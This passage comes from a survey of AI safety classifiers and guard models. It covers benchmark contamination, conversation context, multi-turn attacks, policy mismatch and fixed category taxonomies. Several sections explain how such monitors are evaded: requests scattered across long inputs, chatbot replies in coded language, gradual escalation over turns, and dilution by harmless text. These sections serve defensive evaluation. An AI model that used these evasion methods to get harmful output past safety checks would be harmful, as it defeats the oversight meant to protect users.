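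Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 for the smallest loss of accuracy, 6.5 points. But its accuracy had little room to fall, because the model was already poor at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts and caught only half of the harmful ones.

A more dramatic claim of contamination has weaker support. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts they describe as unseen, which they take as evidence of memorisation. The more likely explanation is that the detector wasn't built for the second test. It is meant to find prompt injections, which are instructions intended to hijack an AI system, but the test consists of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts. The detector flagged almost nothing in either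 group, and Fomin also found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests in a larger collection. The "unseen" prompts also come from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the published benchmarks.

### Withholding a topic from training

Islam and Surdeanu tested whether their classifier fails on harms missing from its training data, as we would expect if guard models only memorised the vocabulary of each harm. They removed every example of four randomly chosen topics from WildGuardMix and retrained the classifier. F1 stayed at 98.9 for misinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and illegal activities, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. Only copyright violations showed a notable drop, from 87.3 to 62.2. If each topic's test set contained only violations, precision was automatically perfect, and the copyright drop means that recall fell from about 77% to 45%.

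The classifier had evidently learned something broader than a list of forbidden subjects. But the test was fairly easy, because the training data still included a second category of misinformation, as well as hate speech and cyberattacks, which may share language with the topics left out. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so any cues in their format or style still worked.

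Changing the dataset reduced F1 much more. The same classifier, trained on all of WildGuardMix, scored 86.9 on that dataset's test set and 55.3 on ToxicChat, though policy shift and prevalence shift account for part of that gap.

Copyright may have been the exception because infringing requests use less alarming language. A request for the full text of a novel sounds much like a request for any other text. A classifier that has learned what dangerous requests have in common is unlikely to flag it without labelled examples or a written policy that covers copyright.

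## Why can the same message need a different verdict inside a conversation?

Better training data can teach a classifier to recognise a violation in harmless-sounding language, but only if the violation is in the text. Someone who writes "yes, do it tonight", for example, could be agreeing to a dinner or to a suicide plan. Raw text leaves out who is speaking, what they are replying to, what has built up over earlier turns, and the setting.

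### What raw text leaves out

The speaker matters because users and chatbots have different roles. If a user writes "I don't want to be here any more", the service should offer help, but if a chatbot writes it to a user, something has gone wrong. On social media, whether a post breaks the rules often depends on the speaker's purpose too. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes Instagram's policy, under which a hateful post may stay up if the person sharing it clearly means to challenge it. A classifier that is given only the hateful words can't apply that rule.

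The verdict on a kind reply can depend on the message it answers. Under Llama Guard's self-harm policy, if a user has hinted at wanting to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation. "I'm here for you, and things will get better" would therefore violate the policy in that conversation, though it is a fine reply to someone who has had a bad day.

Earlier turns can supply the harmful part of a request. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, give the example of a user who chats about schizophrenia and then asks for insults aimed at "a person with this condition". The last message doesn't name the group it targets. Sometimes no message refers to an earlier one, but the user asks a series of acceptable questions whose answers together make up instructions that the policy forbids.

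The right verdict can depend on the setting, meaning where the conversation takes place. A death threat may be a line in a crime novel. A question about the fatal dose of a painkiller is routine in a reference tool for nurses but alarming in a teenager's chat with a companion bot. A bank's customer-service bot has to ask for personal details, though the same request from a stranger would look like fraud. Earlier turns may show that a user is writing fiction, but they often don't show what kind of product the user is talking to, so the company running the product has to supply that information separately.

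### How often context changes a human verdict

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) measured how often context changes a label. It analysed about 8,000 tweets that the same group of annotators had labelled twice, three months apart. They saw each tweet alone the first time and with one to five earlier tweets the second. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic. Many of the tweets contained swear words used only for emphasis. For example, one cursed snakes in reply to news that a missing man had been found inside a python.

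One of the researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose verdict had changed and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of them. In the others, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, or the tweet was unclear with or without context. By that count, context was essential for about 7% of all the tweets.

Results differ in other datasets. In an earlier experiment on 250 Wikipedia comments, context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In a collection of Reddit posts, annotators said they had needed context for 1,410 of the posts they labelled abusive, about a third. Leaving out context therefore seems to cause mainly false alarms on Twitter and mainly missed violations on Wikipedia, and how much context matters varies several-fold between datasets.

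These rates limit how much a classifier can gain from context. If earlier messages settle the label for only 5% or 7% of texts, they can improve the verdict on only those texts. For all the others, they add material that the classifier has to learn to ignore. This may be why models given the context in the Wikipedia and Twitter experiments did no better than models without it, and sometimes did worse. But Dinan and colleagues' classifier did better when it read the earlier turns. Crowdworkers had written the offensive messages in that test to get past a classifier, so the test probably contained many more messages whose meaning depended on what came before.

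### Judging a request and judging a reply

Users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them, so Inan and colleagues treat judging a request (prompt classification) and judging a reply (response classification) as separate tasks, a distinction that comment moderation didn't need. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to steal one from the zoo. The question is safe because it is about a purchase, but the answer encourages theft, so it falls under criminal planning. If the whole exchange received a single verdict of unsafe, the user's safe question would be marked as a violation too. In the opposite case, which is just as common, a user asks for help with a burglary and the chatbot refuses, so only the request is a violation.

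Llama Guard uses the same model for both tasks and changes only the instruction. Each input contains a task, the policy's categories, the conversation and a description of the output format. To assess the tiger question, the developer instructs the model to check the "User" messages. To assess the answer, the developer adds the chatbot's reply to the conversation and replaces "User" with "Agent" in the instruction. The model then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category's code. Inan and colleagues note that none of the moderation tools available at the time distinguished between the risks posed by users and by chatbots.

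In the training data, the two verdicts often differ. Meta's annotators labelled the request and the reply separately in 13,997 pairs, and they marked 6,769 requests and 7,447 replies as unsafe. At least 678 pairs therefore combined a safe request with an unsafe reply. The real number is probably higher, because Meta also generated refusals, which are usually safe replies to unsafe requests.

All of these pairs were single exchanges. Meta took only the first message from each of a set of longer conversations and generated a new reply to it. So the original Llama Guard was trained on no multi-turn conversations, although it accepts them as input. *TRACE* (2026) adapts a later version, Llama Guard 3, by rewording the instruction. The new instruction is to judge the last message in light of the whole conversation, and to treat a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is heading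 towards harm. This gives the model the right rule but doesn't train it to apply that rule.

### Reading the reply with the request

Anthropic ran one classifier on requests and another on replies to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of that arrangement. Attackers could scatter a request across a long input so that no single part looked harmful. They could also get the chatbot to answer in coded language, which the reply classifier couldn't interpret because it wasn't given the request that explained the code.

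Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first assesses the request alone, then repeatedly assesses the reply as the chatbot writes it, together with the preceding conversation. Anthropic's existing request classifier worked well when it was also given the reply, so Anthropic didn't train a special model for this.

Anthropic then set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat and paid people to attack them. The attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. With so few failures, a result at least this favourable to the new system would come up about one time in four even if the two were equally good. The new system's exchange classifier was also built on a larger model than the old reply classifier, so some of the improvement may have come from the model and not from the added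 context. A later system that also used exchange classifiers had 5 serious failures in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as the first exchange-classifier system. This makes the improvement more believable, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the rewards by then.

### Risk that builds up over several turns

Exchange classifiers were designed mainly for replies that make sense only alongside the request. Harm that builds up gradually over a conversation is a different problem. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) argue in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that most safety systems miss it when every exchange looks acceptable, because they judge each exchange separately.

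Their main measure is AUROC, which Fomin reported as AUC. It is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Its chance level, unlike AUPRC's, doesn't depend on how common violations are.

Mishra and colleagues tested two small guard models on 750 dialogues that work towards a harmful request and 222 harmless conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.695, and Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) had 0.997. Every conversation in the test had exactly three user messages. This precaution mattered because, in the collection that supplied the harmful dialogues, all the gradual attacks had three user messages and all the direct ones had one, so a program could have separated the two kinds perfectly just by counting messages.

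Both guard models read the whole transcript, so the comparison shows that two models with the same context can perform very differently, not that context helps. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the researchers' own computer-generated conversations, so a good result on one set of gradual attacks also doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

Qwen3Guard's near-perfect score also calls for caution. Mishra and colleagues describe the harmful dialogues as human-written, but they come from CoSafe, for which Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand single prompts into dialogues and intervened manually when it refused. The harmless conversations came from real users, and the researchers had filtered out any that contained unsafe keywords. A classifier could therefore score well partly by telling the two sources apart. The paper also reports that both guard models flag every harmless conversation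 at 90% recall. A model with that many false alarms at that recall couldn't have an AUROC above 0.95, yet Qwen3Guard's is reported as 0.997, so either at least one of the two figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them in incompatible ways.

### When more history makes detection worse

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested the effect of context more fairly by running the same classifier, the small version of Llama Guard 3, with and without it. The classifier checked every turn and stopped the conversation at the first one it flagged. They set each threshold so that the classifier would wrongly stop 5% of harmless conversations, then counted the attacks in which at least one harmful reply reached the user.

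In four of the six datasets, a language model wrote the attacker's messages. In the other two, human testers wrote the attacks, and the harmless conversations came from WildChat. Each kind of attack targeted both an ordinary chatbot and one instructed to comply more readily.

| Attacker | Chatbot under attack | Missed without history | Missed with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Ordinary | 22.6% | 60.6% |
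| Gemini | Compliant | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT | Ordinary | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT | Compliant | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| Human testers | Ordinary | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| Human testers | Compliant | 68.5% | 69.7% |

Adding the history made Llama Guard 3 miss many more of the machine-written attacks but made little difference to the human-written ones. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the classifier without history still received the latest user message and the chatbot's reply, and lacked only what came before them.

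The choice of guard model mattered at least as much as the conversation history. WildGuard, which reads only the latest exchange, missed 4% to 24% of the machine-written attacks. Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, which Zhang and colleagues ran with the full history, missed 46% to 54%.

The usual explanation for results like these is dilution, in which harmless turns weaken the signal from a harmful one. Suppose a classifier would score one turn of a ten-turn conversation 0.9 on its own, and each of the other nine 0.1. If the classifier in effect averages over the text, it gives the whole conversation 0.18. Scoring each turn separately and keeping the highest score avoids this, but misses harm that exists only in the combination of turns. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that several guard models became less accurate when harmless filler followed a harmful phrase, which dilution may also explain.

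In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by varying how much text a detector reads at once. Their detector calculates how a chatbot's weights would have to change to make it more likely to answer a text with "Sure". It then scores the text by comparing the direction of that change with the direction typical of harmful requests. They applied the detector to windows of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. The test set had 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar length.

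The detector's AUROC was 0.810 when it read one message at a time, 0.761 when it read windows of three, and 0.738 when it read all the user's messages together. The gap was wider in conversations with seven or more user messages, where AUROC was 0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for all of them together. We would expect this from dilution, since longer conversations contain more harmless text.

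The pattern didn't hold when Sheta and colleagues built the detector on another chatbot, Qwen2.5, where the full history did better than single messages (0.591 against 0.561), though both scores are close to chance. It also didn't hold for automated attacks that escalate gradually. On the successful ones, the original detector scored 0.502 with single messages but 0.305 with windows of three, meaning it usually rated the attacker's messages as more innocent than those of ordinary users. The harmful material in these attacks was mostly in the chatbot's replies, which the detector didn't read, and adding more of the user's messages couldn't make up for that.

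In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 779 long conversations, either in full or with the chatbot's replies removed, and measured their recall on a separate collection of attacks. Without the replies, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 75% to 25% at best, and that of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model fell from 99% to 88% at best. Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 55% to 94% when Kim presented the user's messages as a bulleted list, but fell to 34% when the list was numbered. Both lists contain the same messages, so context can't explain the difference between them. Formatting can evidently matter more than whether the chatbot's replies are included. Recall also doesn't measure how many harmless conversations each version would have flagged.

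### Dilution or lack of training?

Besides dilution, a mismatch with the training data may also explain why long inputs cause trouble. A classifier that learned from single prompts or exchanges was never trained to combine information across turns, so a long transcript is an input shift for it. The detector that Sheta and colleagues tested had the same problem, because they derived its typical direction for harmful requests from single prompts. When they derived the direction from conversations instead, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.751. But that trial had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to rule out the mismatch as a cause.

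Joining all the turns into one long text may be the wrong approach. Anuchitanukul and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2021 and built models that process the earlier messages separately from the one being judged, then combine them. They report that this improved performance. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. Its detector compresses each turn into a short numerical summary, looks for patterns across the summaries, and returns to the details of a turn when needed. On 14,038 conversations it had an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with half the false positive rate. This shows that the design can work, but the detector and Claude differ in almost every respect, so the comparison doesn't show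 how much of the advantage comes from handling turns separately.

Most of these findings are compatible if the value of context depends on where the harm is. A reply can be impossible to interpret without the request it answers, so reading the two together should help. Turns before the request help only when the violation depends on them, and otherwise they are noise. Many of the human-written attacks that Sheta and colleagues used probably contained at least one message that revealed the attack by itself, which would explain why classifying single messages worked best there.

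To test this, researchers could train one guard model on whole conversations and run it on the same test set three times, giving it only the latest message, then the latest exchange, then the full history. Annotators would label each message after reading the full conversation and record whether they had needed the earlier turns to decide. The harmless conversations would have to come from the same service as the violations. If the explanation is right, the full history should raise recall at a fixed false positive rate on the messages for which annotators needed it, and leave recall unchanged or lower it on the rest. The Reddit collection that Anuchitanukul and colleagues used already records whether annotators needed context, but only for abusive posts in conversations between people.

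## Can a classifier trained on one policy enforce another?

A classifier can process the whole conversation and still misclassify it if the product's rules differ from those used to label the training data. Policies can differ in three main ways.

One policy may have a category that the other lacks. Perspective API, for example, has no category for self-harm, and OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy has none for weapons or drugs.

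Two policies may have similar categories that cover different content. OpenAI's violence category covers threats and graphic violence. Perspective's closest match is "threat", which, as Markov and colleagues point out, covers a stated intention to hurt someone but not graphic violence.

Two policies may also agree on what a category is about but differ in how much of it they allow. For example, OpenAI's exemption for hateful statements quoted in commentary might not suit a homework app for young children.

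A company using someone else's classifier can sometimes correct a difference in strictness by changing the threshold. This works only if texts that break the new policy mostly score higher than texts that don't. For example, if the new policy prohibits quoted slurs but the classifier scores them no higher than recipes, a threshold low enough to catch the slurs will flag the recipes too. When the categories cover different content, the company can merge two scores by taking the higher one, but it can't split one score into two. If the classifier lacks a category that the new policy includes, the company has no score to adjust for it.

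### A limit that more data can't remove

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error outside the domain it learned from. A domain in their sense is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them, so a product's messages and its policy make up one domain. For any classifier h,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ

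Here εₛ(h) is the classifier's error rate on the source domain, which supplied its training data, and εₜ(h) is its error rate on the target domain, where a company wants to use it.

The divergence d measures how much the source and target texts differ. Two classifiers of the type being considered may disagree with each other at different rates on source and target texts, and d is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair. It is zero if both sets of texts come from the same distribution. Researchers can estimate d without labels, roughly by training a model to tell source texts from target texts.

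The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type can reach. Estimating it requires labels under both policies, so a company cannot do it just by comparing its traffic with the training texts.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. On the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target domain than on the source domain. On the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

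Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little between domains in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter adapted for a new user, where it is reasonable to assume that people mostly agree on what spam is. Content policies often break this assumption, because companies choose different rules on purpose.

Suppose two chatbots receive the same 1,000 messages. The first chatbot's policy forbids 50 of them. The second's forbids the same 50 and 80 requests for tailored financial advice, so the policies disagree on 8% of the messages. A fixed classifier gives each disputed message a single verdict, which is wrong under exactly one of the two policies. Its two error rates therefore sum to at least 8%, however much training data it has. They could be 0% and 8%, or 4% and 4% if it flags half of the financial requests.

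In this example d is zero, and λ is 8% if some classifier can get all the undisputed messages right. A classifier with a 1% error rate under the first policy must then have an error rate of at least 7% under the second, because the two rates can't sum to less than λ. The bound puts the second rate at no more than 9%. Better training under the first policy only moves the error rate under the second closer to 8%.

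An 8% error rate is high when violations are rare. A perfect classifier for the first policy would catch only 50 of the second policy's 130 violations, a recall of 38%. A perfect classifier for the second policy would raise 80 false alarms under the first, and its precision would be 38%.

### What changes if the classifier knows which policy applies

The 8% limit depends on both chatbots receiving the same messages. A disputed message adds to λ only to the extent that both receive it. If only one chatbot received questions about investments, a single classifier could enforce both policies without error, because the subject of a message would show which rules applied.

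*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which removing such a clue makes the task impossible. The source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the target inputs are between 1 and 2. A classifier that labels everything between −½ and 1½ as positive makes no errors on either. Shifting both sets onto the range from 0 to 1 makes them look identical, but every number then needs opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's two error rates sum to 100%. The shift reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

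Methods that train a model to ignore the differences between two kinds of text are meant to correct for input shift, but they can also remove the only sign of which policy applies. Zhao and colleagues prove that a similar trade-off arises when violations are more common in one domain than in the other.

The limit no longer applies if the developer gives the classifier the policy along with the message. One classifier can then, in principle, correctly allow a request for financial advice under one policy and forbid it under another. Ben-David and colleagues similarly note that multi-task learning, in which a model learns several labelled tasks together, can give useful results even when the best models for the separate tasks are quite different. However, it needs labelled data from each task.

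Even a classifier with a fixed taxonomy can partly accommodate different policies if it scores each category separately. The 8% argument applies to a fixed yes-or-no verdict, whereas two customers can act on different scores from the same model. For example, one chatbot's owner can use the score for financial advice and another can ignore it, provided the classifier doesn't mix financial advice into a broader category.

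A classifier also has to learn to follow the policy it receives. When training Llama Guard, Meta sometimes removed the violated category from the prompt and changed the message's label to "safe". The correct label therefore depended on the listed categories as well as the message.

Without training of this kind, a model may ignore the policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, found that image classifiers trained under one policy did far worse when given an unfamiliar one, and that many had become worse at following instructions in general. The researchers also had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, so any fixed classifier's error rates under those two policies must sum to at least 59%. The researchers made both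 extremes deliberately odd, and real policies would usually be closer together.

### How Meta compared tools with different policies

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with older tools that followed different policies. Meta's taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covered crimes that didn't fit the other five. OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective API had no direct equivalent for several of these, so the researchers used three scoring methods, each with its own bias.

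The simplest method takes the highest of a tool's category scores as its overall score and checks whether the test's policy treats the text as any kind of violation. A tool gets credit for flagging a request for bomb instructions even if it flagged the request as hate. But if a tool has additional categories, its correct flags can count as false alarms, as when it flags financial advice that the test's policy allows.

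One-versus-all scoring tests one category at a time. When the category is guns, only gun prompts count as positives. Everything else counts as negative, so the test is strict: a classifier is marked wrong even for flagging a prompt that violates another category. The test also requires a classifier that can be instructed to look for guns alone, as Llama Guard can. On OpenAI's dataset, one-versus-all scoring lowered Llama Guard's scores, partly because Meta's taxonomy doesn't separate hate, hateful threats and violence as OpenAI's does.

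One-versus-benign scoring also tests one category at a time but leaves out prompts that violate other categories, so the classifier only has to tell gun prompts from harmless ones. Inan and colleagues used this method to score OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective, and acknowledged that it can inflate results by removing the hardest negatives.

The table gives the AUPRC of each tool on Meta's test prompts. The last column estimates what a random ranking would score under the easier test, based on the number of prompts in each category of the full dataset.

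| Category | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.578 | 0.19 |
| Sexual content | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.243 | 0.04 |
| Criminal planning | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.534 | 0.35 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Regulated substances | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| Self-harm | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 | 0.01 |

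OpenAI's endpoint ranked violations barely better than chance on guns and regulated substances. Its taxonomy had no category for either. It covered support for violence, but someone can ask how to buy an unregistered pistol without threatening anyone.

A missing category explains these scores better than poor learning does. A classifier that had learned badly in general would also do badly on its own policy, but the endpoint had an AUPRC of 0.856 on OpenAI's published test set. The threshold largely explained the endpoint's low recall on ToxicChat, but it can't explain a low AUPRC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The low AUPRC here means that the endpoint didn't score the gun prompts much higher than harmless ones.

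Results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 support this reading. The published recall figures are consistent with a test set of 35 gun prompts, of which Llama Guard caught 33 and OpenAI's endpoint caught 2. The endpoint's precision and recall also imply nearly the same number of false alarms on harmless prompts for every category, about 60. That would happen if the researchers used the endpoint's highest score across all categories for each prompt. If so, the endpoint flagged only two of the gun prompts under any of its categories.

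This scoring method penalised the endpoint on the categories that OpenAI did have. The endpoint caught 80% of the self-harm prompts, but only a quarter of its flags were correct, because there were about 20 true violations and the same 60 false alarms. Many of those false alarms probably came from scores unrelated to self-harm. Using the self-harm score alone might have raised the AUPRC well above 0.417. The result for guns couldn't improve this way because there is no gun score.

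The result for sexual content is harder to explain. OpenAI had a category for it, yet the endpoint caught only about a third of Meta's examples at the 0.5 threshold. The two companies may have defined the category differently, or Meta's examples may have been unlike the sexual content in OpenAI's training data. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these causes.

A tool can also flag content in a category it lacks. Perspective has no self-harm category but flagged 60% of the self-harm prompts, perhaps because some contained words that raise its threat or insult scores. Only about 16% of those flags were correct, so Perspective would be a poor tool for enforcing a self-harm policy.

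Llama Guard also had an advantage unrelated to policy, because it was trained on the other three quarters of the same dataset, with labels from the same team. Some of its lead therefore reflects its familiarity with these kinds of prompt. That could help explain a gap like the one between 0.857 and 0.666 on violence and hate, but it's unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.798 and 0.035.

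When two policies overlap, a classifier trained on one can enforce the other with little loss in performance. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 while still using Meta's categories, only 0.019 below OpenAI's own model, and rewriting its prompt to fit OpenAI's policy changed the score only slightly. Llama Guard was scored on whether a text broke any rule, so it didn't matter which category it chose. Most content that breaks OpenAI's rules on hate, violence or sex also breaks Meta's. A classifier can therefore score well on a whole test set even if it is useless for one of the product's rules.

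### OpenAI's classifier and Perspective on each other's data

Markov and colleagues ran a similar comparison, testing both OpenAI's model and Perspective on data labelled under each tool's definitions, and then on datasets from other researchers. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| Test data | Category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
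| OpenAI's test set | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw comments | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw comments | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| Jigsaw comments | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Offensive | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| Stormfront (white supremacist forum) | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's model did better than Perspective on OpenAI's own test set in every category that both tools cover. Perspective did better on Jigsaw's comments in every category except identity hate. Markov and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy behind the training data needs to match the intended use.

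Each tool was also more familiar with the kind of text in its home test, so the pattern could partly reflect input shift. But OpenAI had included half of Jigsaw's training data in its own, so its model had learned from comments of this type and still did worse than Perspective in four of the five categories. Perspective had probably learned from more of them, so input shift could still explain part of the pattern.

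The datasets from other researchers allow a more neutral comparison. OpenAI's model was better at finding hate in both the tweets and the forum posts, and Perspective was better at finding offensive tweets. That fits their policies, since hate is one of OpenAI's main categories and Perspective's central concept is rudeness. OpenAI had no category for merely offensive language, so the comparison used its harassment score instead.

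Several other comparisons relied on rough matches like this one. One matched Jigsaw's "threat" label with OpenAI's violence score, although the violence category also includes graphic descriptions. Another matched "obscene", which includes ordinary swearing, with OpenAI's sexual content score. Perspective scored 0.950 on that comparison and OpenAI scored 0.835. Swearing usually has nothing to do with sex, so much of the gap may exist because OpenAI's category covers different content.

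### Public benchmarks disagree about where the line is

It is also hard to say which guard model is best, because policies draw the line between safe and unsafe content in different places. The Qwen team compared the precision and recall of several models across public benchmarks and found that WildGuard matched the labels in Aegis well but was far too strict for OpenAI's test set. A developer who chose a guard model because it did well on one of these benchmarks might find that it does poorly on the other.

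Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, which made its strict and loose modes possible, was a response to this disagreement. It covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. To find examples, Qwen split its training data in half. It trained two models on each half, varying the mix of examples so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked a text as controversial if their labels conflicted.

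Qwen also trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter model without the extra label, which shows how well a single boundary between safe and unsafe content works across policies. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI's test set | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe only | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| Three labels, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 |
| Three labels, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |

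The two-label version scored between the strict and loose modes on all three benchmarks. It scored about 10 F1 points below loose mode on the two permissive benchmarks and about 5 below strict mode on Aegis. This is the kind of compromise that λ describes, although F1 isn't an error rate and the benchmarks contain different messages.

The rarity of violations in ToxicChat may explain part of the pattern, since loose mode could help there even if both benchmarks had the same policy. To measure the effect of the policy difference alone, annotators would have to label the same messages under both benchmarks' guidelines.

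The choice of mode also affects Qwen's headline result. The 8-billion-parameter model has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, but this average uses the better mode for each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model. The higher figure is still relevant to customers who know how strict their own policy is and can choose the right mode. But it gives Qwen3Guard an advantage for a setting that its competitors lack, and the mode for each benchmark was chosen using the test labels.

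The benchmarks differ much less in how they label chatbots' replies than in how they label users' prompts. On six of seven reply benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model's two modes scored within 2 points of each other. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark developers let borderline prompts through because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others prefer to block them. A company therefore has to decide how far it trusts its chatbot before it can decide what its prompt classifier should flag.

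Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label helps only when policies differ in strictness. The model outputs a category as well as a severity, so a customer could be strict about self-harm and looser about violence. But neither mode helps a product that needs to block financial advice, because Qwen's policy has no such category. The label also reflects disagreement between models trained on Qwen's data, and a company's policy may differ from Qwen's on content where those models agree.

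### What it takes to change a fixed taxonomy

Mistral changed the categories in its moderation service by releasing a new model. Mistral's *Changelog* dates the service's release to November 6, 2024. The original model had nine categories, including "dangerous and criminal content". The new model, released on March 12, 2026, has eleven. It splits that category into "dangerous" and "criminal" and adds one for jailbreaks.

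Splitting the category lets customers enforce policies they couldn't before. Under the old taxonomy, a dangerous stunt and a plan to commit fraud raised the same score, so an app for crime writers couldn't block the stunt and allow the fraud plan by changing a threshold. With the new model, it can switch off "criminal" and keep "dangerous". A customer who was happy with the old category can approximate it by using the higher of the two new scores.

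The approximation may not be close, because the definition also changed. Mistral's *Moderation*, the earlier guide to the service, defined the combined category as content that promotes illegal activities or extremely dangerous behaviour, or gives instructions for them. The current guide defines "criminal" as content that describes or promotes illegal activities. Read literally, the new wording includes a news report about a burglary, which the old wording left out. Both definitions are short summaries for customers, and Mistral's annotators may have worked from more detailed rules. If they followed the new wording, the update changed what counts as criminal content as well as the list of categories.

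The other eight categories kept their definitions, but customers still had to move to a new model to get the changes. Mistral deprecated the old model on March 31, less than three weeks after the release, so anyone using it in an automatic filter had to switch and update the filter's settings. Mistral warns that customers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them when the model changes. This applies even to customers who use only the self-harm score, because a new model can give the same message a different score under the same definition.

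A developer making a change like this needs examples labelled under the new categories. Labels for "dangerous and criminal content" don't record whether an example was dangerous or criminal, so a person or another model has to sort the old examples or collect new ones. The developer then has to retrain and test the model, and each customer has to check that its product still works. A customer with an unusual rule can't start this process itself and has to wait for the developer to decide the category is worth adding.

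Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a classifier meant to avoid the problem. *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) argues that no single set of categories is correct for every product, since the same content may be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Shieldstral has no fixed list of categories. The customer writes the policy as a plain-language question, and the model returns a score for the answer "yes".

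## How well do general-purpose categories cover the harms a particular product must stop?

Every product has priority policies, the rules that matter most for it, and a general classifier's categories may leave them out. Three invented products illustrate this. A bank's assistant can explain what a fund is but must not tell customers whether to buy one, or reveal which companies the bank is advising on a merger. A children's game must stop players from swapping phone numbers, and it may ban swearing, which is ordinary among adults. A retailer's support bot must not promise refunds that the returns policy doesn't allow, or agree with an angry customer that the company is useless.

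*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) lists the categories of several widely used classifiers. The table shows the closest category to each rule in three of those classifiers.

| Rule | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: no advice on what to buy | None | Specialised advice | None |
| Bank: no confidential deal information | None | Privacy, at best | Unethical behaviour, at best |
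| Game: no swapping of phone numbers | None | Privacy, at best | None |
| Game: no swearing | None | None | Profanity |
| Retailer: no unauthorised refunds | None | None | None |
| Retailer: no running down the company | None | None, unless defamatory | None |

ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, has only four categories (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment), and none fits any of these rules. General taxonomies do cover some of the most serious risks, such as sexual messages to a child in the game. They mostly lack rules against content that is legal and polite but wrong for the product.

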